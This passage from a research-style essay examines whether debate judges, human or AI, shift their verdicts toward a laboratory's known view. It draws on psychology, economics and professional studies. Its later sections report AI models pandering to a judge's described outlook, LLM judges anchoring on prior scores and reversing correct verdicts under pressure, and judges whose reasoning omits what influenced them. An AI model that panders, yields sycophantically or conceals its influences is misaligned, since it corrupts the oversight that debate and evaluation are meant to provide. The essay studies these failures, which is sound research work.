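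Two other experiments tested the effect of privacy more directly by comparing public and private answers. People who expected an immediate discussion with an opponent, on a topic of little importance to them, shifted by 0.87, while those who expected to give their opinions privately shifted by 0.29. The private shift was two-thirds smaller, so perhaps much of the public shift was only in stated opinions. But the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the private shift could plausibly be zero.

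An answer can also be private without being anonymous, because the experimenter may still know who filled in which questionnaire. In the 1989 experiment, the people who answered anonymously had no audience and knew nobody's views. No group learned the audience's views and then rated the policies anonymously, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift would remain if the ratings were anonymous.

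### Getting along or getting it right

Results may differ between experiments partly because participants had different goals. Chen et al. (1996), in *Getting at the Truth or Getting Along*, studied people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner and believed they knew the partner's opinion. Some aimed to have a pleasant conversation, and others aimed to reach an accurate opinion. The first group was more likely to express attitudes that matched the partner's.

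Their second study also suggests how a shortcut can turn into a real change of view. People who wanted to get along leaned toward the partner's side with little effort. This lean then biased their more careful thinking, and they ended up with opinions that matched the partner's. People who wanted an accurate opinion thought about the issue fairly evenly, and the partner's opinion did not bias theirs.

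If this is how it works, a judge can begin with a shortcut and end with a real change of view. The judge might start from the laboratory's 6 because it is the comfortable answer, then think hard about the expedition. They might find the argument about the adult's own choice convincing, give less thought to the rescuers and sincerely arrive at a 5. More time to think wouldn't correct this verdict, and might only give the judge better reasons for it.

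Accountability can also help people resist the known opinion of the person they answer to, provided they care about being right. In an experiment with a business decision, researchers primed participants to focus on either accuracy or getting along with others, then told them that a member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was a poor one. Some participants expected to explain their decision to this person. Only those who were primed for accuracy and expected to explain themselves decided independently, and they made better decisions than the others, who conformed.

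The business problem had better and worse solutions, so participants who wanted to be accurate could look for the better ones. But on a value question, a judge who wants to be accurate might reasonably treat the laboratory's considered view as evidence about the right answer. Still, the experiments by Chen et al. give some reason for optimism, because the accuracy goal kept people's opinions on an issue free of their partner's influence.

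### Moral judgments and working professionals

The students in Pennington and Schlenker's study gave moral judgments to audiences whose sympathies they could easily guess. In *The impact of accountability on judgments of ethical decisions* (2011), Silva and Simões had 251 participants judge someone else's ethically dubious decision, but those who were accountable did not know the views of the people they answered to. People usually judge such decisions more leniently if the outcome happens to be good.

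Some participants had to account for how they reached their judgment of a decision (process accountability), others had to account for the judgment itself (outcome accountability), and the rest had to account for neither. When the decision had good or neutral consequences, people under process accountability judged it more severely than the other groups did. When the consequences were bad, all the groups tended to find the decision unacceptable.

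These participants had no known opinion to copy. They could have guessed that strictness was the safer answer, but that guess would presumably have made people under outcome accountability stricter too. More likely, having to describe their reasoning made people rely less on how the decision had turned out. Accountability can evidently change people's moral judgments as well as the judgments they state, and the change is not always toward someone else's opinion.

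Being observed can also make people hold back. *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity* describes experiments on people who punish more harshly when they can plausibly deny doing so. Even subtle hints that someone might be watching suppressed this. The participants may have hidden a harshness they still felt, or the hints may have made them examine their motives. Either way, an anonymous answer isn't necessarily better, because removing the audience can also remove a useful restraint.

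Kunka discusses a claim by the psychologists Hogan and Emler that adults' moral reasoning partly expresses the political identity they want to present. If so, a judge could adopt the laboratory's way of arguing along with its answer. The laboratory might then learn very little about whether the verdict was sincere from reading the judge's reasons.

Evidence from people at work is harder to interpret. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement's text. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise whatever the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information. This supports the idea that a known audience affects what professionals emphasise, but people can emphasise acceptable information without believing it is the most important.

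In an interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that accountability almost always influences decisions but that most forms of it do not improve judgment.

How reliably the shift appears is also uncertain. In Wood and Quinn's collection, the results of individual experiments ranged from −0.27 to 1.33. They calculated a shift away from the expected view (−0.41) for one small comparison from Tetlock's 1983 research, with 12 people in each group, but the uncertainty range (−1.22 to 0.40) includes a moderate shift toward it. However, published and unpublished experiments did not differ significantly, so the average is probably not just a product of journals preferring positive results.

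The identity of the audience seems to explain some of the variation. People who expected an expert moved toward the expert's view by 0.71 on average, but those who expected a peer showed no shift (−0.04, from only three experiments). Judges may well regard a laboratory that has written a policy on dangerous expeditions as more of an expert than a peer. However, the experiments with experts also tended to involve factual questions and people who were told to expect a highly persuasive message, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

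### What an anonymous ballot would recover

Deliberate misreporting can't explain everything, since people shift on private questionnaires and, in the cheating case, stayed harsh after the meeting was cancelled. It may still explain part of the larger shift among people who expected an immediate discussion. The shortcut fits the experiments with distracted people, but not the 1989 finding that people shifted only after time to think. A real change of view fits that finding and the cheating case better, and the work of Chen et al. shows how it could begin with a shortcut. All three probably happen, but nobody can estimate from these experiments how much each contributes among debate judges.

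Suppose the judges of the expedition debate read the arguments expecting to explain their verdicts to the laboratory, which then announces that the ballot will be anonymous. A judge who had decided on a 3 but planned to write a 5 can now safely write 3. A judge who adopted the laboratory's answer without forming an opinion would need to start thinking about the question. A judge who came to share the laboratory's view of the expedition will still sincerely write 5.

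A laboratory's judges may vote the same way on signed and anonymous ballots even if they aren't independent, because the laboratory's view could have changed all their minds before the vote. To detect that, the laboratory would also need verdicts from judges who never learned its view.

Promising judges anonymity before they start reading would probably work better, because they would have no explanation to prepare. They would still know about the laboratory's 6, but that knowledge alone may have little effect. In two sets of experiments that Wood and Quinn describe, people who knew that someone would argue against their opinion, but did not expect to hear the argument, showed no significant shift. But those people had no obligation to the speaker, while a judge who votes anonymously still works for the laboratory and may have absorbed its view over months of earlier debates.

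## Why conforming can pay, and what it does to pooled verdicts

A judge who understands the debate perfectly, and is neither lazy nor timid, could still move toward the laboratory's view because agreeing with it may be better rewarded. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s, using models of firms in which a manager evaluates a worker's report but cannot find out whether it was right.

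### A manager with only an opinion to go on

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm evaluates their performance subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number X, such as the best value for some part of a design. A worker can investigate and form an estimate S, which is more accurate the harder the worker tries. The boss also has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will learn more about X, the boss cannot pay for accuracy and can only pay more when S is close to B, because a careful estimate is usually closer to B than a careless one.

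The scheme breaks down once the worker can find out something about B. The worker then earns more by reporting a number closer to B, and time spent learning what the boss thinks may pay better than time spent on X. Prendergast concluded that a firm might do better to drop incentive pay. Workers whose pay does not depend on their reports have no reason to shift them toward B, though they also have no reason to work hard.

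In the expedition debate, the judge's 3 corresponds to S and the laboratory's 6 to B. Value questions fit the model better than most business problems, because a firm often eventually learns whether a design worked. A laboratory that keeps the judges whose verdicts seem sensible to its staff rewards judges for being close to B.

This result depends on how the firm pays people. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker. However, a laboratory that hires judges by the task may struggle to write such a contract. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that employees who compete for a prize may make decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions. The same could happen among judges competing for a promotion.

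Overcoming Bias raises another objection. A boss in Prendergast's model should hide B for as long as possible, yet real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors would think less of them if their subordinates disagreed. A laboratory that has to defend its policies to customers and regulators might similarly want its judges to agree with it.

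### Looking like a good judge

Judges may also conform without being rewarded for agreement, if they want the laboratory to think they are good at the job. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) modelled an expert who cares only about appearing competent, and asked when an employer is better off not seeing the expert's decision.

His worked example can be adapted to a debate with two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Half of the judges are skilled. A skilled judge always recognises the right answer when it is A but can only guess when it is B, and an unskilled judge always guesses. Judges do not know whether they are skilled. A judge who reads the debate as favouring A has a 60% chance of being skilled, compared with 33% for one who reads it as favouring B, so answering A makes a judge look more skilled.

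Suppose first that the laboratory eventually learns whether each judge was right but never sees which answer the judge gave. Judges can only improve their reputations by being right, so they follow their own readings and are right 62.5% of the time. Now suppose the laboratory also sees the answers, and expects them to be honest. Its estimate of the chance that a judge is skilled would be:

| Judge's answer | Right answer is A | Right answer is B |
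|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 50% |

Answering A never looks worse than answering B and sometimes looks much better, so judges who read the debate as favouring B answer A anyway. The verdicts are then right only half the time, and the laboratory can no longer use them to identify skilled judges.

The example is extreme because skill doesn't help a judge when the right answer is B. Prat writes that "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." If skilled judges recognised B three-quarters of the time, that fear could keep verdicts honest, because a judge who believed the answer was B but said A would risk being visibly wrong.

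On a value question, no later event exposes the failure. Even with the milder numbers, a laboratory that saw only the answers would estimate a 56% chance that a judge who answered A was skilled, and a 43% chance for one who answered B, so every judge who wanted to look skilled would answer A. In a real laboratory, A is likely to be the answer its staff expect from a good judge, which may well be their own view.

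In Prat's model, experts can do worse when they are watched more closely, and he cites one finding that fits. Professional investors monitor American pension funds closely, while the many small investors in mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. An earlier comparison found that the shares held by pension funds performed worse than those held by mutual funds. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so the finding only weakly supports the model.

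### A simple model of one verdict

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows how a judge might compromise between honesty and approval. Let s be the judge's own reading of the debate, v the evaluator's view and r the verdict the judge records. The judge chooses the r that minimises

a(r − s)² + b(r − v)²

The first term is the cost of departing from the judge's own reading, and the second is the cost of departing from the evaluator's view. The weights a and b measure how much each of these matters to the judge. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

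r = (as + bv) / (a + b)

The verdict is a weighted average of the two views. In the expedition debate, s is 3 and v is 6. If honesty matters twice as much to the judge as approval does, then a = 2 and b = 1, and the verdict is (6 + 6) / 3 = 4. This is on the line between the two debaters, so the one who argued for refusing does not get the win that the judge privately thinks they earned. With any more weight on approval, the other debater would win.

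If the judge does not know v but expects it to be about 4, the same calculation with 4 in place of 6 gives about 3.3. Only the expected value matters here, however unsure the judge is about v. Hiding the laboratory's view reduces the shift in this case, but it has no effect if the judge expects v to be 6.

Because the formula squares distances, small departures from s carry almost no penalty, so even a weak wish for approval shifts the score somewhat. If the penalties rose in proportion to distance instead, a judge who cared more about honesty would record exactly 3, and one who cared more about approval would record exactly 6. Neither version assumes that judges make the trade-off knowingly.

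### How far people move when a manager sets their pay

The experiment in *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) gives a rough idea of how large the weight on approval can be. In it, 500 students in Lyon rated a painting, a piece of reggae music, a carbon tax and the legalisation of illegal immigrants on scales from 1 to 100. In each round, a manager gave one of three workers 10 points and the other two 5 points each. The manager could look up how well the workers had done on a short quiz and what they thought about one of the four topics.

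In one version, workers learned the manager's opinion and could revise their own before the manager saw it. Workers who had disagreed moved closer to the manager 56.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% in another version where a random draw set the pay. The extra 5 points were worth about €0.28.

Conforming was a sensible strategy because managers favoured workers who agreed with them, although most managers mainly rewarded quiz scores. Workers changed their opinions less when an opinion was important to them or when they lost a point for changing it. They changed their opinions more on the two policy questions than on the painting and the music, which suggests that the pressure to conform also affects answers to value questions.

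Robin and colleagues also measured how much of the initial gap each worker closed, excluding workers who widened it. The average was 42% when the manager set the pay and 19% when pay was random. In the model above, this share is b / (a + b), or 33% with the weights chosen there. In the expedition debate, closing 42% of the gap would raise a 3 to about 4.3, and closing 19% would raise it to about 3.6.

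These figures may not apply to debate judges. The workers' opinions had nothing to do with their task, and nobody had asked them to judge carefully, so changing an answer may have seemed harmless. A judge who takes pride in the work could give honesty much more weight. But a judge could also have more reason to conform, since they could lose a job and not just €0.28.

### A hundred judges with the same lean

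Laboratories can average many judges' verdicts so that individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose 100 judges read the expedition debate independently, and their readings come from a distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If they all report honestly, the average verdict will typically miss 3 by about 1.2 / √100 = 0.12.

Now suppose all the judges use the weights from the model. Each judge's own reading makes up only two-thirds of the verdict, so the standard deviation of the verdicts falls to 0.8 and the random error in their average falls to 0.08, but the average is now 4. The table shows how the error changes as the number of judges grows. It treats 3 as the target because the laboratory wanted to know what people conclude after hearing both sides. The typical error is the root mean square, which combines the random error with the shift in the average.

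| Judges | Typical error if honest | Random error if conforming | Shared shift | Typical error if conforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 |

By this measure, two honest judges do better than any number of judges who all lean a point toward the laboratory. Hiring more judges who lean this way only makes the laboratory more confident in the wrong number. Their verdicts are also closer together than honest ones would be, so a laboratory that measured quality by how well its judges agree would see an improvement.

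A one-point shift changes many of the verdicts. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 20% of honest judges would score the expedition above 4 and give the win to the debater who argued for helping. The shift would raise that share to 50%.

A laboratory that knew the weights could undo the shift by solving the formula for s, but it would have to measure them first, and they presumably differ from judge to judge. If a judge copies the 6, the laboratory cannot recover s at all. The calculation also overstates the honest judges' accuracy, because people who read the same debate can all be misled by the same argument, and averaging does not remove that error either.

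### Deferring to the laboratory as an expert

Moving toward the laboratory's view can be reasonable. Its staff may have studied accident reports and talked to rescue teams, while the judge has only read two short arguments. In Prat's model, too, an expert with a weak signal and strong prior reasons to expect a particular answer should ignore the signal. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters calibrate their own when individual ratings were noisy.

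A judge who treats the laboratory's view as evidence can end up with the same formula as one who wants its approval. Suppose the judge's reading and the laboratory's view are independent, unbiased estimates of the same thing. The best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. A judge who considers their own reading twice as precise as the laboratory's view would set a = 2 and b = 1 and give 4 as an honest estimate. A reader therefore can't tell from the verdict alone whether the judge was learning from the laboratory or seeking its approval.

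Even sincere deference loses information when a laboratory pools the verdicts. Each of the 100 judges combines their own reading with the laboratory's 6, so the average counts the laboratory's opinion 100 times. Counting it only once alongside the 100 readings would give (200 × 3 + 1 × 6) / 201, or about 3.01. The deferential judges report an average of 4, although each reasoned correctly about their own evidence.

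The laboratory already knows its own view, so it learns nothing when judges include that view in their verdicts, and it loses some of the information that only the judges could have given it.

If the laboratory's view rests on facts, such as how often solo climbers need rescue, the laboratory can give those facts to the debaters. The judge can then hear them challenged, and any change of mind will come from the judge's own reading of the debate. Deference is harder to justify when the disagreement is about how much risk an adult may take with their own life, because expertise in building AI systems doesn't obviously extend to that question.

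### What debaters learn from shifted verdicts

With the numbers above, the debater who argues for refusing to help with the expedition should win about 80% of the time but wins only 50%. Training on these verdicts would therefore strengthen the case for helping more than training on honest verdicts would.

Debaters might also learn to use the laboratory's view directly. Suppose the debater arguing for helping reminds the judge that the laboratory's guidelines favour the choices of competent adults. This may not change what the judge thinks about the expedition, but it could make the laboratory's approval seem more important. If b rises from 1 to 1.5, the verdict rises from 4 to about 4.3, and the debater wins. The opponent cannot refute the reminder because it is true, and debate protects judges less well from irrelevant truths than from false claims.

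The opponent has a similar incentive. It has to argue for refusing, but it can argue that the laboratory would really want a refusal, perhaps by quoting the laboratory's published concern for third parties. Both sides would then be arguing about the laboratory's opinion, and the judge would hear less about the expedition.

Economists call a milder version of this behaviour pandering. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) analyses an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker, who can also reject them all. The adviser shares the decision-maker's preferences except for the value of rejecting everything. When that value is moderate, the adviser leans toward projects that look better to the decision-maker, even if another project would be better for both. Debaters in a zero-sum game care about winning, not the judge's interests, so they have even less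 reason to avoid pandering.

Some language models choose which side to defend based on who is judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded how four models answered 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's earlier answer, and asked the model which side it preferred to defend. For example, one model that put duty before retribution faced a judge described as vindictive and sympathetic to vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had favoured earlier.

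The judge model did not actually receive the persona and was told to be objective. With this judge, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the answers they had originally favoured. This is encouraging because it suggests that pandering to an impartial judge may make a debater less likely to win. If the judge really leaned toward a known view, that disadvantage would shrink or reverse. The researchers did not train the debaters on the verdicts, so the study shows that models will adapt to a described audience, but it does not show how such training would change them.

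### AI judges who learn somebody else's view

An AI judge that replaces a human one may still move toward an opinion in its instructions. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a score from an earlier evaluation. They chose this score at random, always below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

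Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lowered its scores the most, by an average of 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the judge to disregard the extra information reduced the shift in the scoring task where the researchers tried these remedies.

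This does not quite match the weighted average in the model above. In closer tests of selected models, the presence of an earlier score mattered, but its exact value made comparatively little difference. The models may partly have been marking down any text that seemed to have failed before. A second experiment, on business data labelled by people, gives clearer evidence of the direction of the effect. When the prompt contained a wrong label from an earlier evaluation, the judge switched 10.18% of its correct answers to that label.

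*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, put more open pressure on nine models. The researchers let each model reach a verdict and then challenged it, for instance by claiming that three independent reviewers all disagreed. This claim changed about 27% of verdicts at the first attempt, compared with about 20% for milder doubts, counterarguments and appeals to expert authority. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed only 2–9%. When the right answer was known, pressure moved verdicts away from it far more often than toward it. The researchers had picked items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary material.

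AI judges may resist pressure to conform better in a debate than in a conversation where a user pushes back. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models accept a counterargument more readily when a user raises it as a follow-up than when they see both arguments and evaluate them together. A debate presents both sides together, but a laboratory's view could still reach the judge as an instruction, separate from the arguments.

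*Context Over Content* (2026) offers the closest parallel to accountability. It added one sentence about the consequences of the verdict and changed nothing else. Across 1,520 responses, the judges became more lenient, and their written reasoning did not mention the added sentence. A human judge's written reasons can similarly hide an audience's influence. However, the leniency was not conformity to a known opinion, because the sentence described the stakes without indicating which verdict anyone wanted.

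Despite these similarities, AI judges may conform for different reasons than people do. A model has no salary to protect and does not prepare to face an employer. Its verdict may shift because a number in the prompt acts as an anchor, or because earlier training rewarded it for giving way to users. Experimenters can also instruct a model to act as if it holds a belief. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, the prompt required AI judges to take their assigned prior belief into account, so their reluctance to change it may have been partly obedience.

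The remedies also differ for human and AI judges. Researchers can ask a model for its opinion in one conversation and test what it tells a user in another, as *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) did by first presenting a user's post as somebody else's. Similarly, a laboratory cannot make a human judge forget its view, but it could run the same AI judge with and without that view in the prompt and measure how the verdicts shift. This comparison would miss a bias the AI judge had learned from training on the verdicts of people who conformed, because that bias would affect its answers with or without the laboratory's view in the prompt.

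## Auditors, performance raters and forensic experts

Most of the experiments described so far used students, who had little to lose by disagreeing with someone they would meet once. People who judge for a living are closer to a debate judge's position, because they have training, a reputation, and a superior or client who can promote them or stop using them. If training and reputation kept people from conforming to their audience's views, we could learn little about professional debate judges from the student experiments.

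### Auditors and the managers who review them

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. A manager or partner at the audit firm then reviews the auditor's work. Auditors often know this reviewer's views, because the two work together for long periods and discuss cases. Auditors also answer to the client, whose management wants the accounts approved.

In *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance*, Duh, Lin and Liao (2016) gave 78 auditors at a large firm in Taiwan a case in which the amount owed by a client's customers had changed unusually. The auditors, who had three to five years' experience, rated from 1 to 10 how far the client's explanation could account for the change. They also listed the evidence they had considered. Some read that their manager distrusted clients' explanations, others read that their manager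 found this client credible, and a third group read nothing about the manager's attitude. About half expected the manager to review their work face to face, and the rest by e-mail.

| Review | Manager's attitude | Belief in the explanation (1 to 10) | Supporting evidence listed | Opposing evidence listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Sceptical | 5.85 | 0.85 | 2.46 |
| Face to face | Unknown | 5.83 | 1.25 | 1.92 |
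| Face to face | Trusting | 6.92 | 2.85 | 0.08 |
| E-mail | Sceptical | 5.46 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| E-mail | Unknown | 5.21 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| E-mail | Trusting | 6.38 | 1.39 | 0.39 |

Averaged over both kinds of review, auditors with a trusting manager rated the explanation 1.00 point higher than those with a sceptical one. That is about 0.7 standard deviations, or 11% of the scale. In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, the gap between students expecting a liberal and students expecting a conservative was 19% of the scale. The questions were too different for a close comparison, but the auditors clearly shifted towards their manager's view too.

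The lists of evidence differed far more than the ratings. The 13 auditors who expected to meet a trusting manager listed one piece of opposing evidence between them, while the 13 who expected to meet a sceptical manager listed 32. The first group listed almost as many items in total as the second, and nearly all of theirs supported the client. This suggests that they hadn't simply done less work, although the trusting manager had also warned against costly investigations.

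When the review was by e-mail, the two groups' lists were much more alike, but the gap in ratings hardly shrank (0.92 points, against 1.08 face to face). Duh and colleagues suggest that people collect one-sided evidence only under stronger pressure because it takes more effort than copying a manager's conclusion. The groups were so small that the e-mail gap is not statistically significant on its own. If the pattern is real, judges whom a laboratory supervises remotely could give balanced-looking reasons for verdicts that have shifted as much as they would under face-to-face supervision.

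### What auditors do when they don't know

The auditors who did not know their manager's attitude gave almost the same ratings as those with a sceptical manager. In *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy*, Turner (2001) found something similar when auditors assessed whether a client's customers would pay their bills. Auditors whose reviewer worried about time spent looking for evidence against the client examined fewer items and mostly followed up leads in the client's explanation. Auditors whose reviewer had expressed no particular concern generally behaved as if the reviewer were sceptical.

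Auditors' training is a likely reason, because professional standards require them to be sceptical. They may also have guessed that a manager would forgive too much doubt more readily than too little. Either way, the known view affected auditors mainly when it differed from what they would have done anyway.

The same asymmetry could affect debate judges. If judges of the expedition debate regard refusing as the safe answer, a laboratory known to favour a 2 might barely influence their scores, while one known to favour a 6 could influence them considerably. A laboratory that tested only the cautious view would wrongly conclude that its judges were independent.

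Auditors can also do better work when they expect review by someone whose view they don't know. Johnson and Kaplan (1991) asked auditors to assess the obsolescence risk of each of 20 inventory items. Those who expected to explain their judgments agreed with one another more, and better understood how they made their judgments, than those who answered anonymously. They could have agreed more because they were guessing at the same reviewer's opinion, but it is harder to explain their better self-understanding that way.

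### Tasks and clients that limit the shift

Some audit tasks leave less room for a manager's opinion. In *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments*, Duh, Chang and Chen (2007) compared a loosely structured task with a more structured one in an experiment with 136 less experienced auditors. In the loosely structured task, a client's profit margin had risen sharply, which the client attributed to new technology and a different mix of products. In the more structured task, the auditors tested the client's purchasing controls and found that prices on two of 32 orders did not match the invoices.

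The auditors rated how likely the client's explanation was to be adequate, on a scale from 0 to 100, once at the start and again after reading the case and learning the manager's attitude. In the loosely structured task, ratings rose by 7.5 points when the manager was trusting and fell by 8.5 when the manager was sceptical. In the structured task, they fell by 6.7 to 8.7 points regardless of the manager's attitude.

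The first of these results is less certain than it looks. The group with the trusting manager happened to start at 62.5 and the group with the sceptical manager at 73.1, so part of each group's change may have been a drift back toward a common average. Their final ratings, 70.0 and 64.6, did not differ significantly, but an analysis that adjusted for the starting points did find a significant difference.

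Debates about values resemble the loosely structured task, because the judge has no checklist for deciding how much weight to give an adult's freedom to take risks.

The facts of a case can also limit the shift. In a 1996 experiment by Mark Peecher, which Duh and colleagues summarise, auditors encouraged to rely on a client's explanations found them more plausible than other auditors did, but only when the client seemed honest. Similarly, a judge in an AI debate might not conform to the evaluator's view if a debater exposes a serious flaw in it.

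Auditors respond differently depending on whom they answer to. In another 1996 experiment, by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, the client faced a potentially expensive lawsuit. According to Duh and colleagues, auditors who answered to the client and knew what it wanted approved the accounts without reservation. Those who answered to a partner known to prefer a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts with a stated reservation, gave one.

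Two later experiments, both reviewed in Bagley's *Evaluation Apprehension* (2007), found no significant effect of the partner's preference. In the first, Gramling (1999) found that audit managers relied more on work by the client's own internal auditors when the client cared more about fees than about quality. In the second, Bierstaker and Wright (2001) found that a client's pressure on fees affected how auditors planned their time and procedures. Both experiments studied planning decisions, and a small experiment can miss a modest effect. Still, the results suggest that the person who controls the money can matter more than the person who reviews the work, and for most debate judges the laboratory would do both.

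### Learning the view before reading the evidence

The timing of the disclosure matters too. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to assess whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who knew it beforehand rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments agreed with it more.

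Both groups knew what the partner thought before giving their final judgment, so both had the same reason to please the partner. The additional agreement therefore probably came from reading the evidence differently, which fits a real change of view better than a deliberate misreport. A judge who knows about the laboratory's 6 before the debate begins might find the argument for the climber's freedom stronger, and the argument about rescuers weaker, than they would have without knowing it.

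Wilks also found that auditors expected subordinates to agree with a supervisor, but did not anticipate that subordinates who had learned the supervisor's view earlier would agree more. A reviewer who tries to correct for conformity may therefore correct too little. According to Duh and colleagues, research on whether reviewers successfully discount their subordinates' conclusions has produced mixed results.

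### Performance raters

A manager who rates an employee can have two audiences: the employee, who will hear the rating and may have submitted a self-assessment, and a more senior manager, who may already have an opinion of the employee. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, cite an experiment on this subject by Klimoski and Inks (1990) as a case in which accountability was linked to flawed evaluations.

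*Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) tested whether employees influence the ratings they receive. Business students played supervisors and rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work, which was either moderately poor or very good. Some saw the subordinate's self-rating, and some expected to give the subordinate feedback. When the work was poor, either condition made the ratings more lenient, and ratings were highest when both applied.

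Raters seem to be lenient only when they have bad news to deliver. In an earlier experiment with 261 undergraduates, reported in *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), self-assessments influenced the ratings of poor performers but not of good ones. This may also be because very good work leaves little room to raise a rating. Debate judges would seldom have to face the losing debater, so the wish to be kind would influence them less than a senior reviewer's opinion.

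In *The social context of accountability*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and half learned that a supervisor had already rated the interviewer badly. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, some expected a reward for accurate ratings, and some expected neither. Participants who were accountable and knew the supervisor's view gave harsher ratings than the others.

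These raters were also less accurate, judged against the true scores for the performance. The error was in the overall level of their ratings.

Two results in the thesis fit Tetlock's account less well. Accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's view showed no gain in complexity of thought or accuracy. Among those who did know it, the prospect of both feedback and a reward for accuracy prevented the predicted decline in how carefully they thought. A laboratory cannot offer that reward for judging debates about values, because those debates have no true scores against which to measure accuracy.

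In *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings*, a related Virginia Tech study, undergraduates expected to justify their ratings to one of their own professors. The study included a control group to check for shifts in decisions, and its results called into question Tetlock's conclusions about how accountability shifts them. All of these rating studies used students or other volunteers as raters, so they are weaker evidence about professionals than the audit experiments are.

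### Forensic experts on the same case files

Courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how likely an offender is to reoffend. In an adversarial system, either the prosecution or the defence hires the expert. The expert knows without being told which answer would help that side, because a high risk score usually suits the prosecution and a low one suits the defence.

Scores from real trials cannot show whether being hired by one side biases experts, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. To avoid this problem, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files, and misled some into believing that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. According to Big Think, each expert scored the same four real past cases.

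The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if hiring had no effect. Murrie and colleagues claim an effect only among "some forensic experts."

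Auditors who agree with a manager may be deferring to someone who knows more about the client. The forensic experts had no such justification, because an expert can't learn how dangerous an offender is from which side did the hiring. The experiment is therefore better evidence of bias than most of the research on auditors.

The shift also gives a laboratory less reason to be reassured by the structured audit task, because it occurred even though both risk instruments are standard and well researched. An instrument that specifies what the expert must score may still leave the expert to decide how serious a particular fact is.

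Most of the experts did not appear to notice their bias. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores so that they could compare themselves with others, but Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not see it in themselves. A laboratory would therefore learn little by asking its judges whether its opinions affect them.

The comparison with debate is imperfect because a forensic expert works for one side of a dispute, while a debate judge is supposed to be neutral between the debaters. The laboratory resembles a side only when judges know which answer it prefers. The experiment also compares prosecution experts with defence experts, so it does not show how far either group's scores moved from those they would have given if they had worked for a neutral employer.

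### Advertising staff and their own departments

An evaluator can influence how people decide as well as what they conclude. In the advertising study *Do the Right Thing*, agency staff looked at 12 advertisements and formed private opinions. They then received research data and were asked to predict how much consumers would like each advertisement. Some expected to have to justify their predictions.

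When they were accountable, research staff and the account staff who deal with clients relied more on the data, while creative staff relied on it less. Each department moved toward the style of decision that its own supervisors respected, which made it harder for the departments to agree with one another.

Accountability had one clear benefit. When the data were a poor guide to consumers' opinions, accountable people gave more weight to their own judgment, which suggests they paid attention to the quality of the data. But they also became more confident in their predictions, whether or not those were accurate.

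A laboratory might recruit a mountain rescuer and a civil liberties lawyer to judge the expedition debate. If each cares what colleagues in their field would think, the rescuer may concentrate on accident figures and the lawyer on consent. Averaging their verdicts could partly cancel these biases, but not a bias toward the laboratory's views that both judges share. Judges who depend on the laboratory for most of their income would be less likely to give weight to their own field's opinion.

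### From these professions to debate judges

Training gives auditors a default when nobody has told them what to think. Debate judges have no established profession to give them a default on questions of value. The laboratory would probably train them itself, and it could teach them its own opinions while teaching them to weigh arguments carefully.

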